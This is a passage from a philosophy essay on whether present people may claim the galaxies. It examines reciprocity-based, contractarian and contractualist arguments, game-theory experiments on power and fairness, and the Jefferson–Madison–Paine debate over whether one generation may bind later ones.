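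The principle might still be demanding. Corvino applies it to the choice between limiting global warming to 1.5°C and allowing 2°C. One estimate suggests that allowing 2°C would make average income 5% lower in 2100. The living cannot tell which projects their poorer successors would abandon, so every long-term investment becomes riskier.

The argument that later people give something back to the living is much less demanding when applied to the galaxies, because few of people's current projects depend on later beings owning a star. Suppose Ann plants an orchard that will not bear fruit for forty years, and Ben lends her the money because they both expect Cara, who is not yet born, to buy the fruit. They need Cara to exist and to be able to pay. They have a reason to leave her five of their 100 acres if she needs that land to pay, but no reason to leave her any if she can pay out of her wages.

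The AI transition could also reduce the benefit that Corvino describes. Investors need people to be alive in the twenty-second century, but not necessarily new people. If present people expect to live for thousands of years, they can be one another's future customers and taxpayers. Successors designed to be content with almost nothing might also repay the bonds.

### Does the benefit create a claim?

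Wiseman's (2025) reply, *On synchronic direct intergenerational reciprocity*, denies that this benefit establishes a relation of justice. Corvino thinks the living and the unborn stand in the relation required by both Gauthier's self-interested reciprocity and fair reciprocity, in which people choose principles from an equal position, as Rawls proposed. Wiseman argues that neither theory requires the relation Corvino has found, and that neither would endorse transgenerational sufficiency in a contract between generations. The objection extends to any theory in which later people directly benefit the living in the present.

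The orchard example suggests why this may be right for self-interested reciprocity. Ann has to offer Ben acceptable terms because he can refuse to lend. Cara cannot refuse anything, and she does nothing to create the expectation that benefits Ann. Corvino accepts that the unborn cannot turn down an offer, but points out that they will be able to do less for the living if they receive too little. But the orchard's soil also yields less if Ann neglects it, and she doesn't owe the soil anything.

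A contractarian can therefore accept Corvino's economics and keep the exclusion argument by specifying in premise 2 that a being is a party only if it can *choose* whether to help or harm the others. Corvino's argument still gives the living a reason to make agreements with one another. If some owners left their successors destitute, everyone's long-term investments might lose value, so the other owners would gain from a rule against it. That rule would protect later beings, but the owners would owe it to one another to follow it, as in Hubin's account of duties with regard to posterity.

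### How much of what we value depends on successors

Later people may also matter to the living in ways that have little to do with money. In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses the word "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks his audience to imagine that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. Scheffler thinks few people would be indifferent, even though they would not live to see it, and that many would lose interest in what they were doing. Cancer research, for example, may take generations to succeed, and much of its value lies in helping large numbers of people over a long period. The same is true of much political reform and environmental protection. He is less sure that people would lose interest in art and scholarship.

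Part of the horror comes from the violent deaths of people we love. Scheffler therefore also considers a world in which nobody dies early but everyone becomes infertile. A review of *Death and the Afterlife*, the 2013 book based on the lectures, quotes him as expecting this to cause widespread "apathy, anomie, and despair".

Corvino thinks this exaggerates how much people's motivation depends on posterity. In one thought experiment, aliens secretly make humanity infertile and tell only a cancer researcher. Her work will no longer save future patients, but she still has her salary, her colleagues' respect and the pleasure of solving hard problems. Corvino expects her to give up only when the news gets out and her funding disappears. If so, the living depend on later people mainly for economic reasons. But automation might change this, since people who no longer needed a salary might care more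 about whether what they did would last.

In a later book, *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that this dependence gives us reasons of reciprocity to care about our successors. They depend on us for the conditions they will live in, and we depend on them for our confidence that what we do is worthwhile. Meijers and Wolters (2020), in *Samuel Scheffler, Why Worry About Future Generations?*, find the step from mutual dependence to reciprocity "a bit elusive". Scheffler's argument faces the same difficulty as Corvino's, because successors cannot withhold the benefit.

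In the review *Scheffler, Samuel. Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Greaves treats reasons of reciprocity as an extension of what Scheffler calls reasons of interest, and raises a dilemma about reasons of interest. On one reading, they are reasons to protect future people because our own lives go better if those people exist. Such reasons would be independent of morality, but Greaves thinks it would be "somewhat grotesque" to give them much weight when the happiness of quadrillions of people is at stake. Scheffler denies that he means this, and replies that future people matter to us in their own right. Greaves argues that, in that case, our interest in their survival adds nothing to our love of humanity or to the ordinary moral reasons for caring about them.

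Gauthier could use only the self-interested reading, because he excludes from the bargain any preferences about how other people fare. If the living may bring their love of humanity into the bargain, later beings will do better, but only because somebody happens to care about them, which is the same protection that Hume's weaker species had.

People who care a great deal about having successors may still not want to leave them much. Meijers and Wolters suggest that Scheffler's view may imply indifference to how many people there are, as long as they flourish. A few million people on Earth might then be enough for the future a novelist or a cancer researcher hopes for, while present people and their heirs owned every other galaxy. Successors designed to carry on our traditions in return for a tiny share of the resources might also be enough, although an author might take little pleasure in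 readers who could not dislike the book.

The wish to preserve what we value could even encourage people to claim galaxies. Scheffler observes that people care about wills because a will seems to let them influence what happens after they die. Someone who wanted a religion or a language to survive might buy a galaxy and allow only followers of that religion or speakers of that language to live there.

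Meijers and Wolters see another way to base a duty on Scheffler's view. If justice requires us to protect people's ability to live by their own idea of a good life, and that ability depends on having successors, we may owe it to our contemporaries to care for future generations. A mutual-advantage contractarian would accept this duty only if the people who wanted successors had enough bargaining power to secure it. If the duty holds regardless of their bargaining power, it is a duty of fairness among the living.

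### Repaying the past by giving to the future

Gosseries (2008), in *Theories of intergenerational justice*, divides the idea of descending reciprocity into two claims. The first is that we owe something to the next generation because we received something from the previous one. The second is that we must pass on capital worth at least as much as we inherited. "Capital" here covers knowledge, institutions and the natural environment as well as buildings and machines.

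Gosseries (2009), in *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity*, compares this with ascending reciprocity, as in the pension schemes that Heath describes, and with double reciprocity, in which parents support their children and the children later support them. None of these models obviously explains why receiving a gift should create a duty. Gosseries suggests that someone who inherits a great deal and passes on nothing is like a passenger who rides without a ticket, because they benefit from the sacrifices of every earlier generation and make none themselves.

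This gives present people a reason to pass on a habitable Earth, but its implications for the galaxies are unclear. A first generation would have received nothing, so descending reciprocity cannot explain why it should not squander what it has. Gosseries adds that every generation can be seen as a first generation with respect to what it discovers or invents. Suppose Ann and Ben inherit 100 acres and then discover another 1,000 across the river. Descending reciprocity requires them to pass on the equivalent of the 100 acres but lets them do what they like with the rest. The galaxies seem to resemble the land across the river, since no earlier generation could reach them.

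One could object that earlier generations developed the science that made the galaxies reachable. Present people may well owe something for that, but they could meet that obligation by passing on the science. They would give up very little by doing so, because sharing knowledge does not use it up.

A more demanding reply is that present people inherited a sky that nobody owned. Gosseries compares generations to visitors to a mountain hut, and one possible rule is that they leave it as clean as they found it. If the galaxies are part of the hut, present people must leave all 20 billion unclaimed or replace whatever they take with something of equal value. They could therefore owe almost nothing or almost everything, depending on whether something that nobody owned or gave away can count as inherited, which the idea of reciprocity does not settle. Corvino would probably say that it does not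 count, since even the builders of the first railways were mainly serving themselves, and the railways merely outlasted them.

Population growth makes the duty harder to specify. If the population grew a thousandfold, passing on the same total would leave each person with a thousandth as much. One generation's failure could also excuse the next. If people owe only what they received, those who inherit no galaxies have no duty to provide galaxies for anyone else.

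Descending reciprocity is a principle of fairness, and people who cared only about their own advantage would have no reason to accept it. Once Ann has received her parents' land, for example, she would often gain by using it up. A rule requiring her to pass it on may be fair, but she would not accept it for Gauthier's reasons.

### Asymmetrical reciprocity and taking turns

Matthias Fritsch makes this departure from mutual advantage explicit in his chapter *Asymmetrical Reciprocity in Intergenerational Justice*, where A gives to B and B gives "back" to C, who has done nothing for either of them. Theories of reciprocity usually base who deserves a return on who contributed, but in *Responses to Critics of Taking Turns with the Earth*, Fritsch (2020) asks who has received something and to whom they should now give.

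Fritsch also answers the objection that people never asked for their inheritance. A gift can create a duty without the recipient's consent if it belongs to an established practice of giving and helped to make the recipient who they are, as language and political institutions do for everyone. But Fritsch accepts that asymmetrical reciprocity must be combined with other moral ideas, such as need and equality, to determine who should receive how much. The division of the galaxies would therefore depend on those other ideas. A division based on need might give later beings enough to live on, while an equal division might give them nearly everything, because they will be so numerous.

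Fritsch's second model, taking turns, offers clearer guidance. In it, generations share the Earth much as people might share a bicycle. A fair turn might require handing the bicycle on in at least as good a condition as one received it, or making sure that it works well for the next rider. Permanent ownership of a galaxy would violate turn-taking however well the owner looked after it, because the owner's turn would never end.

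It is less clear that generations must take turns with the galaxies. Fritsch bases the duty to take turns partly on the fact that the Earth sustains everyone and helps make them who they are. An uninhabited galaxy has not yet done this for anyone. But he adds that if people settled other planets, those planets would come to play the Earth's role in their lives. The inhabitants of a distant planet might then have a claim to a turn with it, even against an owner who had never been there.

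### Reciprocity as equal citizenship

In *Justice Across Generations*, Gentile and Sacconi (2026) introduce articles in the journal *Global Policy* on whether reciprocity can still support justice as populations age and the climate changes. They note that Rawls placed reciprocity between impartiality and mutual advantage. They find two versions of it in his work, a comparative one concerning the exchange of benefits and a noncomparative one concerning institutions that allow citizens to live together as equals who respect one another.

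The first version is hard to apply to generations that never overlap. Rawls later proposed that each generation should adopt the principle of saving it would have wanted earlier generations to follow. Few people alive today would have wanted the Victorians to divide up every galaxy, if the Victorians had been able to. But this test requires people to set aside the advantage of having come first, and a mutual-advantage contractarian has no reason to do that.

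Tiziana Andina, writing in *Global Policy*, doubts that reciprocity can extend to people whose lives never overlap. She proposes a different kind of justice, based on a political community that includes past, present and future generations. Christie Hartley, another contributor, uses the noncomparative version of reciprocity. As Gentile and Sacconi explain, Hartley thinks the citizens of a liberal democracy share the project of maintaining a community of free and equal people, and expect others to inherit it. Their commitment to one another therefore requires them to leave their successors able to continue it.

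Hartley's argument could give later beings more than Corvino's does. Tenants who depended on the goodwill of a galaxy's owner could be rich enough to repay every bond and continue every research programme, but they would hardly be the owner's equals. To be equals, they might need secure property, or at least a share of political power. But the argument begins with citizens who already regard one another as free and equal, whatever their bargaining power. Those citizens also decide whether digital minds will be among the successors who inherit the project.

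## The objection that moral claims do not depend on power

Hartley's citizens regard one another as equals whatever their bargaining power. Some philosophers think that claims of justice in general likewise do not depend on bargaining power. They therefore reject premise 1 of the exclusion argument, that only parties to a mutually beneficial bargain have such claims. If they are right, later beings may have claims even though they cannot bargain.

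### Buchanan and Barry

Allen Buchanan developed this objection in a 1990 article, part of which Farrelly (2004) reprints in *Contemporary Political Theory*. He calls the abilities to contribute and to harm "strategic capacities", because people can use them to influence others who care only about themselves. On the theories he groups as justice as reciprocity, a person has rights only if she has such capacities. Buchanan finds an early version in Epicurus, who held that nothing is just or unjust towards creatures that cannot make contracts about harming one another. He contrasts these theories with subject-centred justice, on which people have rights because of their needs or their nonstrategic capacities.

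Buchanan accepts a more modest principle about joint ventures. If Ann and Ben dig a well together, perhaps only they have a claim to the water. But everyone could still have a general right to some minimum, whether or not they dig. The modest principle is not enough for the exclusion argument, because the galaxies are not the product of anyone's joint venture. A defender of that argument has to say that contributing is the *only* way to acquire a right.

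Gauthier applies the restriction to moral rights of every kind, including the right not to be injured. Buchanan concludes that on this view we would violate nobody's rights by running pain experiments on people who cannot contribute. He thinks the Lockean proviso would not forbid these experiments. Gauthier's reason for the proviso is that a bargain which rewarded past coercion would be unstable, so on Buchanan's reading it protects only people who might take part in a bargain.

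Buchanan's label covers both theories that appeal to self-interest, such as Gauthier's, and theories on which fairness requires a return to those who contribute. Brian Barry called the self-interested kind "justice as mutual advantage". According to Lister (2010), in *Justice and Reciprocity*, Barry rejected it mainly because very strong people can dominate others instead of cooperating with them. Suppose Ann could force Ben to work for her and keep 90 of the 100 units they produce. She would gain nothing from any agreement that gave her less than 90, so terms that most people would call robbery could count as just under such a theory. Barry thought that a theory that lets the strong ignore the weak is not a theory of justice. He wanted people to choose principles from an impartial point of view, where bargaining advantages have no influence.

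### Infants, disabled people and the conquered

Critics often argue that if the theory were true, infants, severely disabled people and conquered peoples would have no claims of justice, or very weak ones. These groups plainly have stronger claims than that, so critics conclude that the theory is either false or an account of only part of justice.

Buchanan's clearest case against mutual-advantage theories is their treatment of severely disabled people. Under these theories, someone who can never contribute would have no right to even minimal support in a rich society. Gauthier thought that old people had earned their care by working earlier, but admitted that he had no such answer for people with severe disabilities.

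Infants cannot contribute yet, but most of them will. Buchanan therefore takes the more plausible version of the theory, which he attributes to Gauthier, to give rights to *potential* contributors. This makes it hard to justify, on grounds of mutual advantage, protecting every newborn but nobody who will be born later. A baby born today and a baby born next year will both be able to work as adults. The first already exists, but neither can bargain or retaliate now. A contractarian could say that the living have to reckon with the first baby because they will one day deal with it, but many of them will also deal with the second.

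Conquered people can usually work, and their conquerors often want them to, but the conquered lack the power to insist on decent terms. Newcomers who found every galaxy already owned might be in a similar position, although nobody would have defeated them in a war.

Buchanan also argues, without relying on our sympathy for such people, that whether someone can contribute depends partly on how others have organised their society. A person with dyslexia and a mild intellectual disability may be unable to hold a job where everyone works with written instructions and contracts, but might manage well among hunter-gatherers. A more complicated economy may produce more but shut some people out, so the most and least capable people can have opposite interests in which economy is chosen. Because that choice decides who the contributors will be, we cannot tell whether it was just to exclude the others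 if we know only what contributors owe one another.

In the valley, Cara could add 10 units by weeding and so claim a share. Suppose Ann and Ben buy machines that raise output from 110 units to 130 and leave no weeds to pull. Cara now contributes nothing, so on Gauthier's theory she can claim nothing, and Ann and Ben get 65 each where they used to get about 53. Present people will make many choices of this kind for later beings, including which work machines do, who owns the machines and what abilities digital minds have. If they then deny later beings a share because those beings have little to offer, they will be relying on a weakness they helped to cause.

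A contractarian could question whether the excluded plainly have rights. Gauthier set out to derive morality from nonmoral premises, and our convictions about disabled people may only express the compassion that Hume thought we would feel for a weaker species. But if no moral conviction can count against the theory, it is hard to say why its results describe morality and not just prudence. Few people are as confident of Gauthier's premises as they are that experimenting on a disabled child would wrong *the child*.

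This conviction does not take later beings all the way to the stars, however. We are surest that infants and disabled people have claims to safety, food and care. Someone could be certain of that and still have no idea whether a person born a million years from now has a claim to a galaxy. If premise 1 is false, the exclusion argument fails, but we still need to know how much later beings can claim. (Whether the living have the authority to settle this on their behalf is a separate question.)

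### How contractarians reply

Contractarians often reply that the excluded will be safe as long as other people care about them. Suppose Cara is Ann's sister, and Ann refuses to cooperate with Ben unless he accepts a law guaranteeing Cara protection and food. If cooperating with Ann brings Ben 30 units and the law costs him 5, he will accept. Ann and Ben can enforce this law as strictly as any other, so Cara's safety need not vary with Ann's mood. But it still depends on Ann's bargaining power, and an orphan whom nobody cared about would have no protection.

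This reply would cover the children and grandchildren of present people fairly well, but it would cover others only if many people cared about posterity in general. Finneron-Burns (2015) notes in *What We Owe to Future People* that affection for our descendants fades considerably as generations become more remote, and most of those who could ever live among the galaxies are very remote from us.

In *Justice as Mutual Advantage and the Vulnerable* (2011), Peter Vanderschraaf offers a reply that does not rely on affection. He argues that the critics assume a contribution requirement, that only contributors may share in the benefits of justice. A society can be based on mutual advantage without this requirement, because people who could help the vulnerable may have a reason to do so if their neighbours would otherwise shun them.

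Suppose Cara is always in trouble, while everyone else in the valley has good and bad years equally often. The others help one another: in a good year, each gives 2 units to a neighbour in trouble, for whom the help is worth 5. Each of them gains 1.5 units a year on average. They then extend the rule to Cara, which requires each of them to give another unit in good years and lowers the average gain to 1 unit a year. Anyone who refuses to help Cara loses all claim to future help. A person who refuses in a good year keeps 3 units but loses an average of 1 unit in every later year, so anyone who expects to need their neighbours for more than about three years does better to help. Cara never has to threaten anyone, because the others enforce the rule.

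Beings who do not exist yet could benefit from a convention like this. Present people might agree to shun anyone who took a galaxy from a common reserve, and this could work even though the beneficiaries would not be born for a million years. But the people in the valley could also keep the original rule, which leaves Cara out and gives each of them 1.5 units a year. Both rules are stable, and everyone with a say does better under the one that excludes her. Vanderschraaf answers critics who think a society based on mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable by showing that mutual advantage *allows* it to, but he does not show that self-interested people would choose to protect them.

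The convention also works only while people need one another. Someone who could live on what her own machines produced would have little to fear from being shunned. A permanent division of the galaxies might happen only once, leaving others no later chance to punish whoever took too much.

In *Minimal Morality* (2018), Michael Moehler limits mutual advantage to a last resort for settling conflicts between people whose moral ideals differ too much for them to agree in any other way. People who share richer ideals can live by those. Moehler can therefore accept much of the critics' case, because he does not expect mutual advantage to account for everything we owe to infants or disabled people.

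Later beings could gain a good deal from Moehler's view if present people share an ideal that includes them. If they do not, the dispute must be settled in the minimal layer, where later beings have no more power than before. But Moehler's view also weakens the exclusion argument. If bargaining accounts for only one layer of morality, the argument shows at most that later beings have no claims in that layer.

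### Unable or unwilling

Contractualists reject premise 1. But Rawls also thought that people's willingness to do their part depends on others doing theirs, and Barry objected that a theory based on reciprocity would still exclude people who cannot provide benefits.

Lister defends Rawls by distinguishing people who are unable to reciprocate from people who are unwilling. Someone who refuses to do her part fails to treat others as equals, but a severely disabled person who cannot contribute disrespects nobody. In Lister's view, only unwillingness releases others from their duties. Later beings cannot refuse to reciprocate, so their failure to do so should not count against them.

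Lister also separates duties that depend on reciprocity from duties that do not. We must not torture even a torturer, and we must rescue a drowning stranger who would not have rescued us. These duties concern how badly off someone is, regardless of how much others have. A duty to share fairly is comparative, and Lister thinks its purpose is to create a relationship in which people recognise each other as equals. Lister reads Rawls as accepting a duty to help establish just institutions, but no duty to share resources fairly outside common institutions. A being in a distant galaxy who shares no institutions with the galaxy's owner might therefore have a claim to rescue, but no claim yet to an equal share.

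### Rawls's just savings principle

Rawls gives later people a claim to more than rescue, because his just savings principle concerns how much each generation should save for the next. People behind the veil of ignorance know that they all belong to the same generation and cannot change what earlier generations saved, so if they were purely self-interested they would vote to save nothing.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls deals with this by assuming that everyone cares about somebody in the next generation. Arrhenius and Andersson explain why one generation of concern might be enough. A grandfather who cared only about how his son fared might help his son use up resources that the granddaughter would need. But the grandfather knows that his son cares about her, so he has a reason to consider her too. This chain of concern can continue through every later generation.

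Rawls assumed that the parties in the original position care about their descendants. The philosopher Jane English pointed out that this conflicts with his own reasons for leaving benevolence out, which were to rely on weak assumptions and to avoid deciding whom people care about and how much. Barry objected that Rawls had added the assumption solely to get the right answer about future generations.

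Arrhenius and Andersson add their own objection. If someone plants a bomb in a park and it kills several children today, the act is wrong because of what it does to the children. If the bomb instead has a timer and kills children several generations from now, most people would condemn the act for exactly the same reasons. On Rawls's account, however, the later children's rights rest on a chain of affection that leads back to the people in the original position. Much like the contractarian reply that Cara is safe because she is Ann's sister, this account gives little protection to a being whom no family loved.

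Rawls later dropped the assumption about affection and asked instead which savings principle people would have wanted earlier generations to follow. This is a clear improvement, because each generation then counts for the same reason. But Gardiner has argued that the proposal has problems with the first generation, which has no predecessors, and with choices that affect how many generations there will be. A decision about the galaxies could raise both problems, because nobody before the present generation could have saved them, and how people divide them may determine how long civilisation lasts.

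Even if Rawls can solve these problems, his principle might secure less for later beings than it seems to. He thought each generation should save until just institutions were firmly established, after which no further net saving was necessary. Present people might satisfy such a principle by passing on a well-governed solar system with enough wealth to run it. But they would have to leave more if later beings could not live as equals under owners who held everything else.

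It is also unclear what present people should save. Rawls measures people's shares in "primary goods", such as liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, which he thinks everyone needs as a free and equal citizen. He draws this list from ideas that people in a democratic society already share. Arrhenius and Andersson observe that these ideas have probably changed a good deal over the past two hundred years and may change again. If the living use their own list to decide what their successors need, they favour their own conception of a good life, which is the kind of bias Rawls wanted political principles to avoid.

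Arrhenius and Andersson argue that contractarians cannot avoid the objection by applying their theory only to societies that resemble our own. In their example, Ada is born while her society is still a liberal democracy, and Bea is born after it has become authoritarian. If it would be unjust to make Ada suffer by using up resources, it would be just as unjust to do this to Bea, who did not choose when to be born.

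### Who sits in the original position?

Rawls might have avoided the problem of savings by bringing every generation into the original position. He considered including everyone who will ever live, or everyone who could ever live, and decided that either would "stretch fantasy too far".

There is also a logical difficulty, because who will ever live depends partly on what the people in the original position choose. Finneron-Burns sets out Parfit's reasoning. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a child a few months earlier or later, somebody else would have been born. A decision to divide the galaxies would change where people lived, whom they met and when they had children. After a few generations, the population would probably be entirely different from the one that would have existed if half the galaxies had been left in reserve. We would therefore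 need to know which decision had been made before we could say who was entitled to take part in making it.

Including every *possible* person avoids this circle but creates other problems. Almost all possible people will never exist. If they want to exist, they may favour whatever principle creates the most people, even if each person has very little. It also seems odd to give a vote to someone who will never exist if the vote goes the other way, and so cannot be harmed or wronged by the result.

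Finneron-Burns concludes that no plausible choice of members for the original position can account for future people, and turns to Scanlon's version of contractualism. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject. This test does not involve an original position, so we don't need to decide who belongs in it. We can ask whether someone who came to live in a universe where everything already had an owner would have good reason to reject the principle that allowed it.

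Finneron-Burns argues that Scanlon's theory avoids the non-identity problem. If so, a later person could object to a division of cosmic resources even if she owes her existence to it. Cormack (2019), in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, similarly relies on the idea that we can wrong people without harming them. For example, a child born into slavery may exist only because slavery brought her parents together, but her owner still wrongs her.

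Scanlon's test would probably entitle later beings to more than rescue. An owner with a thousand galaxies loses little by giving one up, while someone with no land may depend on the owner for everything, so the landless person's objection looks stronger. But the test gives no obvious reason to insist on equal shares once everyone has plenty. Cormack infers only humanitarian obligations from the claim about wronging, and relies on indirect reciprocity to explain our distributive obligations to later people. That explanation faces the difficulties that Reglitz and others have raised for reciprocity.

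Gardiner argues in *A Contract on Future Generations?* that neither Gauthier nor Rawls adequately connects the generations, and that contract theory may need to be rethought or replaced by a version designed for the purpose. But the two theories have this problem for different reasons. Contractualists such as Rawls want to recognise the claims of future people but have not worked out how to represent them, whereas on Gauthier's theory future people have no claims to represent, apart from any that arise through the links between overlapping generations.

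### How people treat those without power

Psychologists and economists have studied how people treat those who cannot retaliate. They often use the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses, with neither getting anything after a refusal. Nelissen et al. (2009), in *Take it or leave it*, report that proposers usually offer close to half and that responders often refuse offers below 30%. In the dictator game, the second player has to take whatever the first gives. Dictators typically give about 20 to 30% of the money, although they could keep it all.

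Michel Handgraaf and colleagues, in *Less power or powerless?* (2008), varied how much power the recipient of an offer had. Offers fell as the balance of power shifted towards the person making them, as a contractarian would expect, but rose again when recipients had no power. Handgraaf and colleagues attribute this rise to a change in how the people making offers saw the situation, in which they felt responsible for a completely powerless recipient. Recipients did not foresee this, and preferred having a little power to having none.

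If the same thing happened on a larger scale, later beings might do better before they existed than just afterwards, when they had enough power to seem like rivals but too little to insist on good terms. That is speculative, and a more recent experiment found no such rise. Gordon and Puurtinen (2025), in *Fairness is What You Can Get Away With*, put 256 students in Finland into groups of four, in which one person repeatedly divided 100 points. The other three could contribute to a fund that might take away the divider's points for that round, and the experimenters varied how easy it was to take the points away.

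| How easily the three could block the divider | Points the divider kept | Points dividers later called fair to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Easily | 34 | 30 |
| With moderate difficulty | 37 | 30 |
| With great difficulty | 48 | 38 |
| Not at all | 49 | 45 |

An equal share would have been 25 points. Dividers kept almost the same amount when the others were powerless as when the others could resist only with great difficulty. Unlike in the 2008 experiment, dividers faced three people over 20 rounds and had to leave each of them at least 10 points, so the two results do not flatly contradict each other. But it seems that later beings could not count on extra generosity towards the powerless.

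Power may change what people do without changing how much they care about others. In *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014) had pairs of students in Zurich bargain over who would do 300 simple sums. Refusing an offer doubled the work, and the experimenters varied which player would then have to do most of it. Across 98 completed games, offers shifted with the balance of power, but the amounts participants gave to the Red Cross did not.

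These experiments cannot establish whether later beings have claims, because how much dictators give does not settle whether recipients have a right to the money. The results bear more directly on philosophers' predictions about behaviour. They count against the idea that people give nothing to those who cannot retaliate, and so offer some support to contractarians who rely on the concern of third parties. However, all the recipients were living people or a charity that helps living people, and the sums were small.

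The last column of the table also gives a reason for caution about moral intuitions. After the game, dividers whom nobody could resist said on average that 45 points was fair to keep, while those whom the others could easily block said 30. Recipients' answers stayed between 30 and 36 and did not rise steadily with the divider's power. People alive today who consult their own sense of fairness about the galaxies will be in the position of the dividers whom nobody could resist.

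## The objection that the living have no authority to bind everyone later

Present people might distrust their own sense of what is fair to keep and leave later beings a generous share of the galaxies. Later beings could still object that nobody had the authority to decide this for them.

In the valley, Ann and Ben might keep 20 acres each and set aside 60 for Cara, who is not yet born. They also decide that she may grow only wheat and never sell, and that nobody may ever change these terms. Cara will have more land than either of them, but she can ask who gave them the right to decide how she would live. Her complaint concerns legitimacy, or the right to make decisions that bind other people, while a complaint about the size of her share would concern justice. If she had instead taken part in a fair vote and lost, she might have too little land but no complaint about who decided. An essay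 from Edinburgh University Press (2024) argues that the literature on relations between generations is seriously at fault for paying so much attention to justice and so little to legitimacy.

### Jefferson's nineteen years

The American statesmen Thomas Jefferson and James Madison argued in their letters about whether one generation may bind another. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, dated 6 September 1789, Jefferson denied that it has any right to do so. He took it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is a right to use property and take what it produces, but not to use up the property itself. Jefferson argued that when someone dies, his land returns to society, and his children or creditors may receive it under society's laws but not by natural right. He reasoned that if owners could burden their land with debts that outlived them, they could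 consume several generations' produce in one lifetime, and the land would then belong to the dead.

To work out how long a generation may bind itself, Jefferson first imagined that all its members came of age together at 21 and died together 34 years later. At 21 they could take on a debt for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Real generations overlap, so he turned to a mortality table by the French naturalist Buffon and calculated that half of the people over 21 alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that no debt, law or constitution is valid for longer, and that enforcing one after that would be "an act of force, and not of right".

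Jefferson illustrated the point with a hypothetical loan. Louis XV's generation borrows from Genoa, spends the money on food and drink, and promises that after 19 interest-free years France will pay 12⅝% a year for ever. This is roughly what a 5% loan would cost each year if the unpaid interest compounded for 19 years. Jefferson thought the next generation would owe the lenders nothing.

Jefferson did not consider the power to repeal laws an equivalent freedom for successors, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can all keep a law in force after most people have turned against it.

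Under his principle, present people may manage the earth as they please during their own time, without permission from their ancestors or descendants, but they have no power over the next generation's use of it. Monticello's *Generational Debt* infers that people may claim no more than they can fairly use before they die. Nobody could reach another galaxy in an ordinary lifetime, let alone use two and a half. Anyone who later bought such a claim would not have a secure title either. Jefferson compared people who held perpetual monopolies and hereditary privileges to honest purchasers "of what the seller had no right to convey", and thought that reimbursing them would be generosity.

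The nineteen-year limit fits a population of constant size with ordinary lifespans, where newcomers make up half of all adults by the time half of the original adults have died. If the people who divided the galaxies never died and the adult population doubled every thirty years, newcomers would match the original owners in number after thirty years and outnumber them by about a thousand to one after three hundred. Yet the division would never expire if we counted only deaths, as Jefferson did. His principle protects the living from the dead, and it is unclear how it would help newcomers who want land from owners who are still alive.

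### Madison's reply

Madison replied in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, dated 4 February 1790. If nature gave the earth to the living, he wrote, it gave them only the earth in its natural state. The dead improved it, and those who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. A generation may also borrow for purposes that serve the unborn as well as the living, such as repelling a conquest. It may even borrow mainly for posterity, as Madison thought the United States had perhaps done. In both cases, 19 years may be too short to repay the debt. In Madison's view, the living have no complaint if the burdens they inherit do not exceed the benefits.

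He also thought it would be dangerous for laws and constitutions to keep expiring. Most property rights depend on ordinary laws, so if the laws lapsed, people who wanted the old rights back would fight people who wanted new ones. Property would lose value as each deadline approached, and steady work would pay less than clever speculation. A constitution that lapsed every 19 years would never gain the respect that comes with age, and the country might sometimes have no government at all.

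Madison therefore relied on tacit assent, which he thought we may infer when people do not openly dissent. He argued that even majority rule depends on it, because people must once have agreed unanimously that the majority would decide. Without tacit assent, no law would bind a person coming of age until either everyone agreed to every law again or the newcomer expressly agreed to majority rule.

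Madison's point about improvements gives little support to the owners of unvisited galaxies, which are still in their natural state. Owners could perhaps charge later beings for the probes and the knowledge behind them, but hardly for the stars. His argument from expiry is stronger. The nearest large galaxy is about two and a half million light years away, so a nineteen-year title would lapse long before any ship arrived, and few people would pay for the voyage. But this is a reason for very long leases, which could still end. Madison also hoped that Americans would keep Jefferson's principle in view as a "salutary curb on the living generation".

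### Paine on governing beyond the grave

A similar dispute soon became public in Britain, where Edmund Burke had quoted declarations from the reign of William and Mary in which Parliament submitted the English people and their posterity to the Crown for ever. Paine replied in *The Rights of Man* that Parliament had been delegated the right to act for the people then living, but had merely assumed a right to control posterity until the end of time. He argued that nobody could have delegated this second right because nobody had it. In his view, the Parliament that expelled James II tried to usurp power over the unborn, much as James had usurped power over the living.

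Paine held that old laws still bind because the living could repeal them but do not, and "the non-repealing passes for consent". A clause that forbids repeal can never gain consent in this way.

This distinction matters for the proposal to put a nightwatchman on every probe. If later beings could change the property laws and chose not to, Paine could say that they accepted the original titles. Machines that enforced those titles against any later vote would rule out this acceptance, the only thing that might have made the titles legitimate. Forethought's version, in which a universal vote could update the rules, fits Paine's standard better, though Jefferson would ask how easily such a vote could succeed.

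### Otsuka's conditions for consent

Silence is weak evidence of consent when people have no alternative, as Hume argued with his example of a man carried aboard a ship asleep. In *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, Michael Otsuka (2006) holds that political authority comes only from the free, rational and informed consent of each person governed. On his account, remaining in a society counts as consent only if people could afford to leave and had either a wide choice of other societies or, if it would suit them, a plot of land where they could live under their own laws.

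Otsuka therefore requires anyone who takes unowned resources to leave enough for everyone else to acquire an equally advantageous share. He rules out bequests and lets individuals secede if no suitable ungoverned land is left. These conditions also address a gap in Jefferson's scheme. Bertram (2004), in *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?*, quotes Otsuka's point that periodic renewal of the laws does nothing for people who have just come of age. Someone who turns 21 the day after a vote would have to wait 19 years for the next one.

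A division of every galaxy would violate almost all of these conditions. A newcomer who disliked one owner's rules could only move to another owner's property. Otsuka allows landowners to impose very strict rules on anyone who chooses to enter, but only when shares are equal. Someone born on an owner's property with no land of her own has not chosen to enter. Ending bequests would return each galaxy to common use when its owner died, but this would help later beings very little if owners lived for millions of years.

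The standard may be too demanding for any government to meet. Bertram asks whether Jefferson's puzzle counts against the idea that authority rests on consent. In a comment on the post, the political theorist Jacob Levy argues that the problem must defeat either consent theory or the claim that any state could be legitimate, and he leans towards giving up consent theory. On this basis, a defender could say that the division is no worse than the United States Constitution, which living Americans never approved either. But Americans can amend their Constitution, though with difficulty, and they can emigrate.

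### Power over people who do not yet exist

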